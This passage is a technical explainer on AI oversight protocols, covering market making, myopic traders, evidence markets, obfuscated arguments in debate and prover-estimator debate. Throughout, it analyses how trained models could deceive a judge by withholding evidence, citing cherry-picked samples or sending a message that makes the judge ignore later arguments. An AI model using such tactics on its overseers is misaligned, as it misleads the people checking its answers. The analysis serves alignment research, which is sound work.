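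The judge can avoid this problem by using quoted predictions. If a head counts as 1 and a tail as 0, the number of heads is a sum, and the judge can follow the strategy from the induction proof, which needs only one argument for each of the 199 questions. Shah agreed that a judge could use such a strategy here but did not think it reasonable to assume that the judge would find one for every question people might want to ask. In a summary of the proposal for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah similarly doubted that training would reach the right endpoint unless the judge guided it very specifically.

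### What a myopic trader takes as fixed

The dispute over myopia began with a variation in which the transcript has room for every coin. Suppose there are ten coins, seven of them heads, and ten arguments. The trader could reveal all the coins, the judge would answer 7, and a well-trained predictor would give 7 from the start. Shah suspected that the trader would learn to sometimes reveal nothing, to keep the predictor from settling on 7.

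The last step shows how this rewards the trader. The judge has seen six heads and three tails, and the remaining coin is a head. The judge answers 7 if the trader reveals it and 6.5 if not. If the trader reveals it half the time, the predictor's best estimate beforehand is 6.75, and the trader earns 0.25 either way.

Hubinger called this strategy "highly non-myopic". Shah disagreed, because the trader earns more at that very step than it would by always revealing the coin. The disagreement was about what the trader takes as fixed. In Shah's version, the trader compares two strategies, each against a predictor that has already adapted to it. Hubinger's trader takes the current predictor as given and chooses the argument that would move it furthest now. Hubinger does not call a trader myopic if it stays unpredictable because unpredictability has kept the predictor unsure, since its present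 action does not cause that benefit.

Hubinger framed this in terms of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes. Evidential decision theory also counts what the action is evidence for, such as what a good predictor has already forecast, and updateless decision theory chooses the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance. Hubinger wants a causal decision-maker that is myopic, meaning that it cares only about its immediate reward. The distinction matters to him beyond market making because he thinks a myopic model that used either of the other theories could still deceive its trainers, whereas a fully causal one could not.

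This answers the argument about habits, but the trader can also be rewarded immediately for staying silent. Suppose the prediction is 7 and the trader, taking that as fixed, withholds the last coin. The judge answers 6.5. If the trainers score the last argument against that answer, the trader earns 0.5 for staying silent and nothing for revealing the coin. A causal, myopic trader would therefore stay silent too, unless the judge treated silence differently. With 100 coins and ten arguments, the trader that reveals heads and tails equally often is also myopic in Hubinger's sense, since it can't earn more than 0.5 at any step against the predictor it faces.

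Shah then asked how to train the kind of trader Hubinger wanted. Hubinger suggested starting with a policy gradient method, which makes an action more likely if it earned more reward, and counting only the reward for the current step. This would remove one incentive to plan ahead but would not guarantee a myopic model. For that guarantee, Hubinger would rely on the proposal's myopia checks and cross-examination, but said it was still unknown whether these would work.

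Shah replied that training was the part that would fail. The trader's task is hard to analyse because it is neither a standard problem for a single learner nor a two-player game. Training rewards each argument only for its immediate effect, yet each argument changes the transcript that the trader sees next. As a test, Shah asked whether the predictor would end up reporting the truth in the coin example, given unlimited data, model capacity and exploration, and guessed that it would not. By contrast, Shah thought one could prove that training debaters against each other reaches the equilibrium of the debate game, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Shah also thought one could prove that imitative amplification would reach the truth about the coins.

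Shah considered writing a short program to test this. The arithmetic above supports Shah's guess for this judge, since neither version of the example has an endpoint where the predictor is right and the trader has nothing to gain. It doesn't show whether the guess holds for a judge who follows the strategy in the induction proof.

Hubinger nevertheless regards the need for a myopic trader as an advantage. Debaters have to plan over a whole debate, so they can be myopic only in the sense of ignoring later debates. In *AI safety via market making*, he argues that once a model plans several steps ahead, it is hard to tell whether its plans stop at the end of the debate. In market making, an overseer only has to detect whether the model plans ahead at all. Gho and colleagues also list myopia among the framework's attractions, but they describe myopic agents as blind to past information, whereas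 Hubinger's trader reads the whole transcript and disregards only the future.

### Evidence in fragments

A trader that plans ahead might release its evidence a little at a time. Christiano found this flaw in Grace's scheme of paying an expert for each change of mind. Whether market making has the same flaw depends on how the trainers measure a move.

Suppose the probability of yes starts at 0.5 and there are six pieces of evidence. Three each triple the odds of yes, and the other three each cut the odds to a third. The six cancel out, so a trader that presents them all at once earns nothing. It earns more by presenting the evidence for each side separately.

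| Order of presentation | Successive predictions | Total distance | Total D_KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for yes, then all for no | 0.5, 0.96, 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| One at a time, alternating | 0.5, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.82 |

If the trader is rewarded for the distance the probability moves, fragments bring a larger total reward than bundles, because evidence moves a probability most when it is near 0.5, and alternating the fragments keeps it there. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Hubinger uses for open questions, rewards large moves disproportionately, so here the two bundles bring almost twice the total reward of the fragments. A myopic trader would begin with a bundle under either measure.

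Both totals assume a predictor that reacts to each piece of evidence as if nothing else were coming. If the predictor knew that the trader would reveal all six pieces, it would stay at 0.5 throughout, and the trader would earn nothing from either order. To keep earning, the trader would sometimes have to withhold the remaining pieces, as it does with the coins.

### Misleading samples and a judge who stops reading

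A trader that stays silent or gives only fragments says nothing false. Shah also worried about false statements, and about a judge who listens to more kinds of argument than the induction proof allows. Suppose the judge wants the sum of 100 numbers, and the predictor's estimate of about 1,000 is already correct. The trader writes that it picked two of the numbers at random, found 20 and 30, and therefore expects a total of about 25 × 100 = 2,500. In fact, it deliberately picked two of the largest numbers.

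The trader can profit even if the judge gives the sample little weight. At a weight of only 1%, the judge's estimate moves from 1,000 to 1,015. If the reward is the distance the estimate moves, the trader earns 15, while every honest argument for the right total earns nothing.

Hubinger replied that a temporary effect does no lasting harm if some later argument can undo it. The trader could then remind the judge that only the strict strategy guarantees the right total, or question the saved copy of itself about how it chose the two numbers. Once the predictor has learned that such a correction follows, the misleading sample no longer changes its prediction.

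If the number of rounds is fixed, however, the trader can save its misleading sample for the final turn, when nobody can correct it. Under the stopping rule Hubinger had in mind, the loop continues until the predictions stop changing, and the trainers throw out questions that take too long. A misleading argument that moves the prediction would then lead to another round, in which the trader can correct it.

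But that rule can end the loop too early when the predictor is right. In the example with ten coins, suppose the predictor outputs 7 both before and after the first coin. Its prediction has already stopped changing. If the loop ends there and the coin was a head, the judge answers 1 + 9/2 = 5.5, and training penalises the predictor for its correct 7. The induction proof doesn't have this problem because a single accepted argument gives the judge all it needs to answer.

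Shah mainly objected to Hubinger's reply that the correction has to fit in the transcript. A judge who has seen ten coins out of 100 can't be corrected by an eleventh argument if the transcript ends after ten. Hubinger answered that a correction can be very short if it quotes the predictor. The trader could write that the predictor's most probable answer to "Should the judge be convinced by argument X?" is no, so the judge should not trust X. Shah granted that if the judge trusts quoted predictions and training does not fail, market making could in the limit solve any computable problem. The predictor's quoted answer about X may be wrong, though, especially early in training.

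A reader named Ofer described a case in which the trader's first message persuades the judge to give an answer as far as possible from the predictor's estimate and to ignore everything that comes after it. Making the trader myopic doesn't prevent this, because the message earns the largest possible reward immediately. Cross-examination doesn't help either, since the judge never reads it. Ofer noted that debate appears to have the same problem.

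If there is one such message for yes and another for no, the predictor can't settle on either answer. Whenever it learns to expect the first message, the trader can earn more with the second. More generally, Shah stated that no answer is stable if, for every answer the predictor might give, including the true one, the trader can say something that would make the judge give a different one. At best, the predictor would then give the true answer with some probability. Another reader imagined the predictor telling the judge to run out of the room. Once the judge leaves, no later argument has any effect, so the prediction is stable.

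None of this affects a judge that follows the strategy in the induction proof, because it ignores every argument that isn't in an accepted form. That rule is easy to specify for a program, but a person has to read an argument before rejecting it, and by then it may already have influenced them.

### Making withheld evidence matter less

Another approach accepts that traders choose what to reveal and limits what they can gain from that choice. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) design a market where traders can submit evidence as well as bet, and the evidence can decide the outcome. Their main example is a market on which language model is better at a task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its correct answer, and the market closes once it has collected K questions.

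The market then draws the winner at random, with chances that depend on the share of questions each model answered correctly. For two models with shares θ₁ and θ₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₁ − θ₂)/τ)),

where the temperature τ controls how much a lead counts.

A trader who has bet on the second model may want to hold back a question that only the first can answer. Someone else's question will take its place, perhaps one that only the second can answer. If K is 100 and this swap changes the score from 51–49 in the first model's favour to 50–50, the first model's chance of winning falls by half a percentage point at τ = 1 and by about 5 percentage points at τ = 0.1.

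A high temperature therefore leaves little to gain from withholding evidence, but it also makes the result less reliable. At τ = 1, a model that answers every question correctly still loses 27% of the time to one that answers none. Collecting more evidence avoids this trade-off. With 10,000 questions and τ = 0.1, withholding one changes the odds by about 0.05 points. Hossain and colleagues prove that in this case a trader who submits all their evidence and reports their true belief could gain at most a small amount ε by switching strategies, whatever the other traders do. The proof doesn't cover invented evidence. They leave that to a separate check by a language model, and traders can stake money on a dispute.

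Hubinger's judge can't dilute the trader's influence in this way, because the transcript is short and one model writes all of it. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) also relies on having many sources. Its mechanism pays forecasters according to how well their reports predict a later participant's report, much as Hubinger's loss compares the predictor's output with the judge's final answer. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium if the later participant also sees enough reports from other people that were hidden from the earlier forecaster. In the coin example, the judge sees only the coins that the trader chose to reveal.

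### Paying for each argument's value in hindsight

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh change the reward itself, paying copies of one model for how much each piece of information improves an evaluator's decision. Let aₙ be the decision that looks best after the first n pieces, U(a) the value of decision a, and cₙ the cost of piece n. The true value of the piece is

Vₙ = U(aₙ) − U(aₙ₋₁) − cₙ.

The evaluator doesn't know this value, so the reward is its expected value given every piece that anyone has supplied by the end. This is called the marginal value mechanism.

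Their earlier example shows how this differs from paying for immediate effects. In it, a misleading fact raises a probability from 0.1 to 0.4, and then a second fact lowers it to 0.2. The decision is which probability to report, and its value is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If information is free, the rewards are as follows.

| What the copies supply | Reward for the first copy | Reward for the second copy |
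|---|---|---|
| First fact only | 0.311 | 0 |
| First fact, then the second from another copy | −0.047 | 0.092 |
| Both facts together from the first copy | 0.044 | 0 |

The 0.311 is also the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Hubinger's trader would earn for moving a prediction from 0.1 to 0.4. Hubinger's trader would keep this reward after a correction, but here the correction turns it into a loss. The first copy can predict that another copy would profit by adding the second fact, so it does best by supplying both facts itself.

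The rewards always add up to the total improvement in the decision, as judged at the end, minus the costs. Moving the decision back and forth therefore earns the copies nothing overall. They could still gain by agreeing to stop early, since the first fact alone earns 0.311 and the two together only 0.044. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore don't fix the number of copies, so a newcomer can profit by breaking any agreement to stay quiet.

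The theorem describes the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each copy makes its best move at every point in the game, given how later copies would respond. A piece of information is inextensible if no later copy can profit by adding to it, given the replies that the addition would provoke. Such a piece resembles a winning opening in debate, which has an answer to every objection. At the equilibrium, the first copy supplies the inextensible piece that looks most valuable on its own, and all later copies add nothing.

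The first copy still earns a reward when training succeeds, because the marginal value mechanism compares that copy's information with what the evaluator would have decided without it. Hubinger instead compares the trader's argument with the estimate of a predictor that may already have anticipated it. The later copies earn nothing at the equilibrium, but the threat that they will speak keeps the first one honest. In practice, training might therefore have to maintain the ability to refute a bad first piece of information, even though it no longer rewards that ability.

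The theorem also assumes that the evaluator draws the right conclusion from whatever it reads. When the model makes a statement, the evaluator takes as fact only that the model said it, and weighs that as evidence. Ofer's message would not work on such an evaluator, so the theorem doesn't show how to protect a human judge from it.

Even with this ideal evaluator, a true and useful claim can go unsaid. In the earlier case, defending the right answer costs 100. Suppose the better of the two options is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and the first two pieces cost 0.1 each.

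| Pieces supplied | Option chosen | Reward for piece 1 | Reward for piece 2 | Reward for piece 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | – | – |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | −1.1 | 0.9 | – |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.9 | −1.1 | −99 |

Since piece 3 would cause a loss of 99, the second copy can safely refute the first. The first copy predicts this and says nothing, so the evaluator stays with option 0.

The outcome changes if the better option is worth 1,000. Piece 3 would then earn 900 after its cost of 100, so a copy would supply it if anyone supplied piece 2. Knowing this, the second copy doesn't supply piece 2, and the first earns 999.9 for the true claim without anyone having to pay for piece 3.

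## How errors in quoted predictions add up, and a later protocol built to tolerate them

Even with the right incentives, some of the predictor's answers will be wrong until training ends. Shah objected to the induction proof on the grounds that the judge would treat such answers as correct when the trader quoted them. In the list of eight, one planted error was enough to push a correct total towards a wrong one. A long list may contain many such errors, and they add up quickly.

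### How often a long total goes wrong

Suppose the predictor makes a slip on each question with a small probability e, independently of its other answers. On a single number, a slip means misreading the entry. On a longer list, it means giving something other than the sum of the predictor's own two half-sums. The total of N numbers rests on 2N − 1 questions, counting the one about the whole list, so the probability that it is free of error is

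(1 − e)^(2N − 1).

With 1,024 numbers and one slip per thousand questions, the chance of no slips is 0.999 to the power 2,047, or about 13%. Two slips might cancel out, but nobody could rely on that.

| Length of list | Questions | Totals free of error, e = 0.001 | Totals free of error, e = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| 32 | 63 | 93.9% | 99.94% |
| 256 | 511 | 60.0% | 99.5% |
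| 1,024 | 2,047 | 12.9% | 98.0% |
| 1,048,576 | 2,097,151 | Practically none | Fewer than one in a billion |

The judge's checks would not reveal the problem. For lists of any length above one, an overseer would find that the predictor's answer equals the sum of its own answers for the two halves 99.9% of the time, even as the share of correct totals fell from 99.7% for pairs to 13% for lists of 1,024 numbers.

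The training signal is equally unreliable. The judge's final answer for the whole list depends on the other 2,046 questions, so at least one error affects the target on about 87% of lists of this length. Training would usually penalize a predictor that gave the true total.

Assuming that mistakes are independent is pessimistic here, because a trained model's mistakes tend to cluster, for instance on lists with many carried digits, and this leaves more lists with no mistakes. If all the mistakes fell on one list in a thousand, 99.9% of totals would be correct.

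### Training upwards and examining at random

Shah expected training to start with the smallest questions and work up, which would keep most wrong half-sums from being used for longer lists. But this works only if the predictor becomes extremely accurate on each length before training moves to the next. If training moves on while the predictor still makes one error per thousand, only 36% of the half-sums are right by the time it reaches lists of 1,024.

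To get 99% of those totals right, the predictor can make an error on only about one question in 200,000. To be 95% sure that its error rate is that low, an overseer would need to see it answer about 600,000 test questions without an error. For sums, a program could run all these tests, because each takes only a lookup or an addition, but running that many would be impractical for questions that need a person's judgement.

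Hubinger's alternative, switching to a sub-question some percentage of the time, amounts to examining quoted predictions at random. How well this works depends on how often training gets down to single entries. Suppose the list has 1,024 entries, and at each step training follows a quoted prediction half the time, picking one of the two halves of the current list at random. It then reaches a given entry about once in a million runs. If it always continues down to a single entry, it reaches that entry once in 1,024 runs, which is no better than opening entries at random.

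Hubinger also suggested choosing the sub-questions where another visit would help most. This would work much better, but it requires a way to identify those sub-questions. In a halving debate, the honest debater identifies them.

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, uses the same reasoning to identify a general limit on random checks. They are enough if an argument is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only when it has many flaws. For any other argument, someone has to know where to look. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters would know, but their experiments with human debaters gave them reason to doubt it.

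### When nobody knows where the flaw is

An obfuscated argument is one that both debaters know is wrong, although neither can find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A fast test shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime and supports this with two further claims, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but reliably choosing the false one, at this split and at every later one, would amount to factoring the number.

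The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest side's proof that the test works, claiming that it contains a mistake that is hard to locate. A judge who checks steps at random will find that every step of the honest proof is correct, and so is almost every step of the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this case would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that searching for factors is much harder than following a proof. They were more worried about physics questions because, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every one they had been studying.

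In their recipe, a debater who has to defend an answer picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim holds and supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

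Honest arguments looked similar. Barnes and Christiano laid out two of them as trees, and less than half of each tree already had around 30 steps. An error in any one of many steps could undermine the conclusion. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side at the end of a branch, and they thought this was probably too much to ask.

Market making has the same weakness, though it is harder to see. The induction proof assumes that someone will exploit any wrong answer that the judge's accepted arguments could correct. But a trader with limited computing power may not find the error, so the predictions may stop changing while one of them is still wrong.

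### Writing out every step

One way to avoid obfuscation is to have one debater write out every step of the argument, instead of splitting it in stages, and the other dispute one step, as in cross-examination. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains this approach, which its developers call doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The steps include predictions of what a person would say, so the judge needs at most one human judgement to check the disputed step. An honest debater who can do the calculation can also check each step and find any flaw.

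The drawback is the length. Suppose an AI system can solve a problem in 1,000 steps of its own, but each would take 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full text would have a million steps. If the opponent knows which of the system's 1,000 steps is wrong, a debater can write out only those 1,000 and then expand the disputed one, for a total of 2,000. But if neither debater knows, the opponent may have to expand them all, which brings the total back to about a million.

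*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a possible repair, in which the second debater tests whether the first can solve the kind of problem it relies on. With factoring, for example, the second debater could multiply two primes in private and ask the first debater which range contains the smaller prime. The repair depends on the second debater being able to create a similar-looking problem whose answer it already knows, which is possible in some cases but not others.

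### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

In June 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a debate in which nobody has to locate the flaw in a dishonest argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls the two models the prover and the estimator. The prover breaks claims into subclaims, and the estimator only has to say how likely each subclaim is. In the version of July 2026, the debate goes as follows:

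1. The prover answers the question yes or no. The estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes, and the prover earns a small starting reward in proportion to the probability on its own answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, which also fixes a probability for each one separately.
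4. A rule agreed in advance works out what these probabilities imply for the current claim. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover named, the prover earns a reward proportional to the gap. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses the same amount.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats with that subclaim as the current claim.
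6. After a fixed number of splits, the judge decides the last claim directly. The prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from the judge's verdict, and in which direction.

The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. The prover has to point to a bad estimate, whereas the opponent of a false answer in the halving debate had to point to the false half. If an argument is so tangled that neither model can find its flaw, the estimator can spread its doubt over all the subclaims, and the prover can't show that any one estimate is wrong.

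How much an error in a subclaim matters depends on how the main claim uses that subclaim. The 2026 version calls a breakdown ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, regardless of how the errors coincide.

Suppose six of nine studies support a drug, and the claim is that most of them do. The conclusion changes only if at least two of the six turn out not to support it. If exactly two of the six, picked at random each time, failed to support the drug, each would fail a third of the time and the conclusion would always be wrong, so ρ is 3. If all nine studies supported the drug and the claim were that all nine do, one failure would change the conclusion and ρ would be 9.

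The weight on the reward grows by a factor of ρ at each stage. With one split and ρ = 3, the weights are 1/9 for the starting reward, 1/3 for the comparison after the split and 1 for the judge's verdict. Suppose an honest prover knows which studies support the drug and correctly answers yes, but the estimator gives the claim a probability of only 0.1.

| What the estimator does | Starting reward | After the split | Judge's verdict | Prover's total |
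|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.111 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Gives the claim 0.1, then tells the truth about the studies | 0.011 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.311 |
| Gives the claim 0.1, then shades its estimates to match | 0.011 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.311 |

In the second row, the true estimates imply a probability of 1, and the prover earns a third of the 0.9 gap. In the third row, the estimator hides the inconsistency by giving each of the six studies a probability of 0.7. The prover picks one study, says its probability is too low, and earns 0.3 when the judge finds that the study supports the drug. In both rows, the estimator loses 0.2 by lying.

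Suppose only four of the studies support the drug and neither model knows which four. The prover still answers yes. The estimator gives the claim a probability of 0, gives each study a 4/9 probability of supporting the drug, and puts the total at exactly four. These estimates are consistent. If the prover picks any study and bets that 4/9 is too low, it wins 5/9 with probability 4/9 and loses 4/9 with probability 5/9, which averages zero. The estimator therefore defeats the false claim without identifying any study that doesn't support the drug.

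### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two halves. The first covers a debate with d splits in which an honest prover knows the answer to every subclaim that may come up and gives a breakdown that is ρ-stable at every split. This prover earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average against any estimator, however powerful. In the example, this bound is the 1/9 in the first row.

The other half concerns dishonest provers. For any prover, some estimator with somewhat more computing power keeps the prover's average reward to at most 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small amount η. This bound holds even if the prover's breakdown is unstable or full of subclaims that nobody can settle. Stability therefore affects only whether a true answer can win. A prover whose only argument for a true answer is unstable may lose, because the protocol provides no way to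 distinguish that argument from an obfuscated one.

The prover therefore answers almost all questions correctly once training reaches the right equilibrium, in which the prover does as well as it can against an estimator that always adapts to it. To approximate this in training, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover. It also notes that developers can tell whether training has succeeded from the prover's average reward, which falls below a known level if training fails. Market making has no such signal, because a wrong prediction can look as settled as a right one.

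The "somewhat more computing power" can be a large amount. With q subclaims per split, the bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, about 134 million for nine subclaims. The bound also grows as η shrinks, and η has to be small compared with 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody could run that procedure in practice. The theorem shows that a suitable estimator exists, but training would have to find it.

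The theorem has also changed since 2025. The first version defined stability in terms of each subclaim's probability given the subclaims before it, which led to an error in the main result. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and joined the original three authors on the 2026 version.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem, which again examines subclaims at random, but under a strict condition. The first debater breaks a claim into subclaims and commits to an answer for each. The second debater calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to those answers and wins immediately if the sensitivity exceeds ρ. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, with higher chances for those that matter more, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the original answer is false, each run catches the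 first debater with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

For splits into nine with ρ = 3 and five levels, that is at least one run in 243, whereas a full search would cover 59,049 final subclaims. The second debater never needs to know which subclaim is false. This guarantee holds for each question separately rather than on average, and honest play is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. As before, the protocol requires the honest side to have an argument that can survive a few errors.

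### What stands behind a stated probability

In both market making and prover-estimator debate, the judge has to rely on a model's opinion about a claim the judge can't check, but the reason for relying on it differs.

| | Quoted prediction in market making | Estimate in prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|
| What the model states | Its most probable answer | A probability for every combination of answers |
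| Who can challenge it | The trader, when training visits that question | The prover, in the same debate |
| What a successful challenge earns | A reward for moving the prediction | A reward for naming the direction of the error |
| What settles the challenge | An argument that may quote further predictions | The next round of estimates or, at the end, the judge |

A quoted half-sum can be trusted only if training has already dealt with the question it answers. An estimate puts the estimator's reward at risk immediately, but the prover can follow up only one subclaim in each round, so most estimates are still not checked directly.

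The two methods also handle doubt differently. Quoting only the most probable answer helps with sums, but if many answers are each slightly doubtful, the judge never learns how much doubt there is in total.

Suppose both models can determine that a number is not prime and that its smallest factor lies in one of ten ranges, but neither can determine which. For each range, the predictor's most probable answer, with 90% confidence, is that the range contains no factor. A judge could confirm that all ten answers are quoted accurately and still wrongly conclude that none of the ranges contains a factor, so the number is prime. The trader can't correct any of the ten answers without finding the factor.

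An estimator in the same position gives each range a 10% chance, with the constraint that exactly one of them contains the factor. Its estimates then correctly imply that the number is not prime. The judge in market making could get the same result by accepting only the steps of a fast primality test. That requires choosing a breakdown that the models can follow down to its smallest steps, before knowing where they will get stuck.

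### Which questions about a sum are stable

The next calculations are inferences from applying the definition of stability to sums, not results from the papers on these protocols.

An exact total is as unstable as a claim can be. If a list of 1,024 numbers is halved repeatedly, ρ is 2 at each of the ten splits, so the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, a run would be guaranteed only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false total. Splitting the list directly into single entries takes one split with ρ = 1,024 and gives the same figure.

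For exact sums, the older halving debate is much better, because a debater who can add knows which half is wrong. Prover-estimator debate loses that advantage in order to handle cases where nobody knows which half is wrong.

Suppose the 1,024 numbers are all digits from 0 to 9, and the question is only whether they add up to more than 4,000. The prover states a minimum value for each entry, and these minimums add up to 4,608. If the true total is 4,000 or less, the prover has overstated the entries by a total of at least 608. It can't have overstated any entry by more than the value it gave, so the entries with false minimums must account for at least 608 of the stated 4,608. If the second debater picks entries with probability proportional to their stated values, each pick has at least a 608/4,608 chance, or about 13%, of finding a false one. So ρ is at most about 7.6, and 22 picks are enough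 to catch a false claim 95% of the time.

The 22 would stay the same for a list of a million digits if the total and the threshold grew in proportion. The advantage disappears as the threshold approaches the total. If the question is whether the sum exceeds 4,607, one false entry can decide the answer. A judge who tried to find the exact total by asking about one threshold after another would therefore end up asking unstable questions.

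ρ depends on how the prover breaks down the question as well as on the question itself. If the prover splits the list into halves and claims a minimum for each with no slack, the conclusion again depends on both claims, and ρ is 2 at every level. The wide margin helps only if the argument still holds when some subclaims fail. Splitting the list once into its 1,024 entries makes that possible, but this is infeasible for prover-estimator debate, where the computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, and better suited to the protocol of Li and colleagues.

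A wide margin would also make errors in quoted predictions less harmful. Suppose the predictor makes a mistake on one question in a thousand, and each mistake is equally likely to move the sum up or down by 10. About 87% of totals over 1,024 numbers would contain a mistake, but the total would typically be off by only about 14. A true total of 4,608 would fall to 4,000 or less only if downward mistakes outnumbered upward ones by at least 61. The margin protects the answer here only because the mistakes are independent. A predictor that read every digit above zero as one lower would take roughly 920 off the total of a typical list, which would bring it below 4,000 and make the answer wrong.

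### Barnes's reservations

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, summarised the first version of the protocol for other researchers. Beth Barnes, who with Christiano had described the obfuscated arguments problem, replied that the technical work was impressive but should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading.

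Her main point was that the difficulty had always been to reject obfuscated arguments without also rejecting honest arguments that are long and fragile. A judge who only had to reject obfuscated arguments could ignore every argument that might be obfuscated. In her view, the new protocol did not solve the examples that she and Christiano had originally given, because the honest arguments in those examples were not stable.

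Barnes saw two ways debate might still work. Obfuscation might be rare in practice, either because such arguments are hard to construct or because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for anything they know. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, a new protocol might detect when debaters understand enough to find a flaw quickly, and accept long arguments in those cases.

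Irving agreed with this assessment and said that his group hoped to run more experiments with people and build datasets to look for obfuscation. Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, asked why Barnes would not count the result as significant news. He thought it should be significant news for most people who knew of the problem, unless they already believed that obfuscation threatened only honest arguments. He also asked whether she was concerned that the theorem's estimator might be too inefficient to matter in practice.

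Barnes also objected to the stability condition. As she understood it, an error in the conclusion had to be smaller than the largest error among the subclaims, which would exclude any argument where errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The 2026 definition allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each split, so a proof with nine essential steps at each level now qualifies with ρ = 9. But the honest prover's guaranteed reward then shrinks as fast as the chance of finding one flaw by random search, so her objection now applies to the size of that reward rather than to which arguments qualify.

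Another commenter asked what would happen if the prover knew where a flaw was and the estimator did not. Irving answered that the theory assumes two similar models with access to the same know-how. A much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator could not defend against.

### Evidence that fails together

Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary also gave a reason to expect stable arguments to exist. If each basic claim has enough independent pieces of evidence behind it, a majority vote among them will almost always be right, and the argument can tolerate a few errors. They acknowledged that someone would need a reason to believe the evidence was independent.

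A 2026 note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, works out what happens when errors in the evidence are correlated. Its author does not work on debate and says that no specialist has checked the analysis, but its central example is easy to verify. Take eleven pieces of evidence, each wrong 10% of the time. If they fail independently, a majority vote among them is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If they all share one hidden flaw, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, and adding more pieces of the same kind does not help. Measuring the error rate of any single piece gives 10% in both cases.

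Weaker correlations between the pieces' errors also limit what a vote can achieve. If the errors of any two pieces have a correlation of only 0.01, then by the note's calculation even ten billion pieces are worth no more than 100 independent ones.

A flaw that affects a bare majority of the pieces does more damage than the shared blind spot, which the note presents as the worst case. Suppose that about 18% of the time, a random six of the eleven pieces fail together. Each piece is still wrong only 10% of the time, but the vote is wrong 18% of the time.

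The 2026 definition of stability already allows for this, because it limits how often each sub-answer is wrong but lets the errors coincide in any way. For eleven pieces that all support a claim, ρ is 11/6, and 11/6 of 10% is the same 18%. The revised theorem therefore doesn't require the evidence to be independent. But the revision drops the 2025 result that independent evidence always yields a stable argument, and it leaves open how often honest provers can find such an argument.

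As a partial defence, the note suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates with the same prover and distrusting majority votes when the correlation is too high. This estimate needs a long record, and a patient prover could behave well until it had built one up.

No rule about how the models argue can fully protect against correlated errors in the judge's verdicts. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the summary, imagined people who always rate pleasant claims as probable and unpleasant ones as improbable. A prover could choose subclaims that force the estimator to contradict either the judge or itself, and the estimator would lose either way. Irving agreed that this was a big issue, because debate is only a faster way to approximate the answer people would reach by judging every branch of the argument, and a systematic bias can make even that answer wrong. He thought some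 protocols might still withstand certain kinds of systematic error.

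## When a market that cannot be exploited is also right: results from market theory

A judge with a systematic bias could leave a market settled but wrong. Hubinger's definition of an unexploitable market does not mention the truth. Mathematicians and economists have proved that certain other markets do reach the truth, but their proofs rely on conditions that market making only partly meets.

### Logical induction: a market in mathematical statements

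*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies a reasoner who must assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A judge faced with a long sum is uncertain in the same way, because the list of numbers fixes the total and the judge lacks only the time to work it out.

The reasoner's probabilities are prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A slow process, such as a group of mathematicians submitting computer-checked proofs, adds to a list of proved statements. Each day, traders buy and sell shares at the posted prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible profit grows without limit while its possible loss never exceeds some fixed amount.

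Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50. Every share it buys from then on gains 50 cents, so its profit has no limit.

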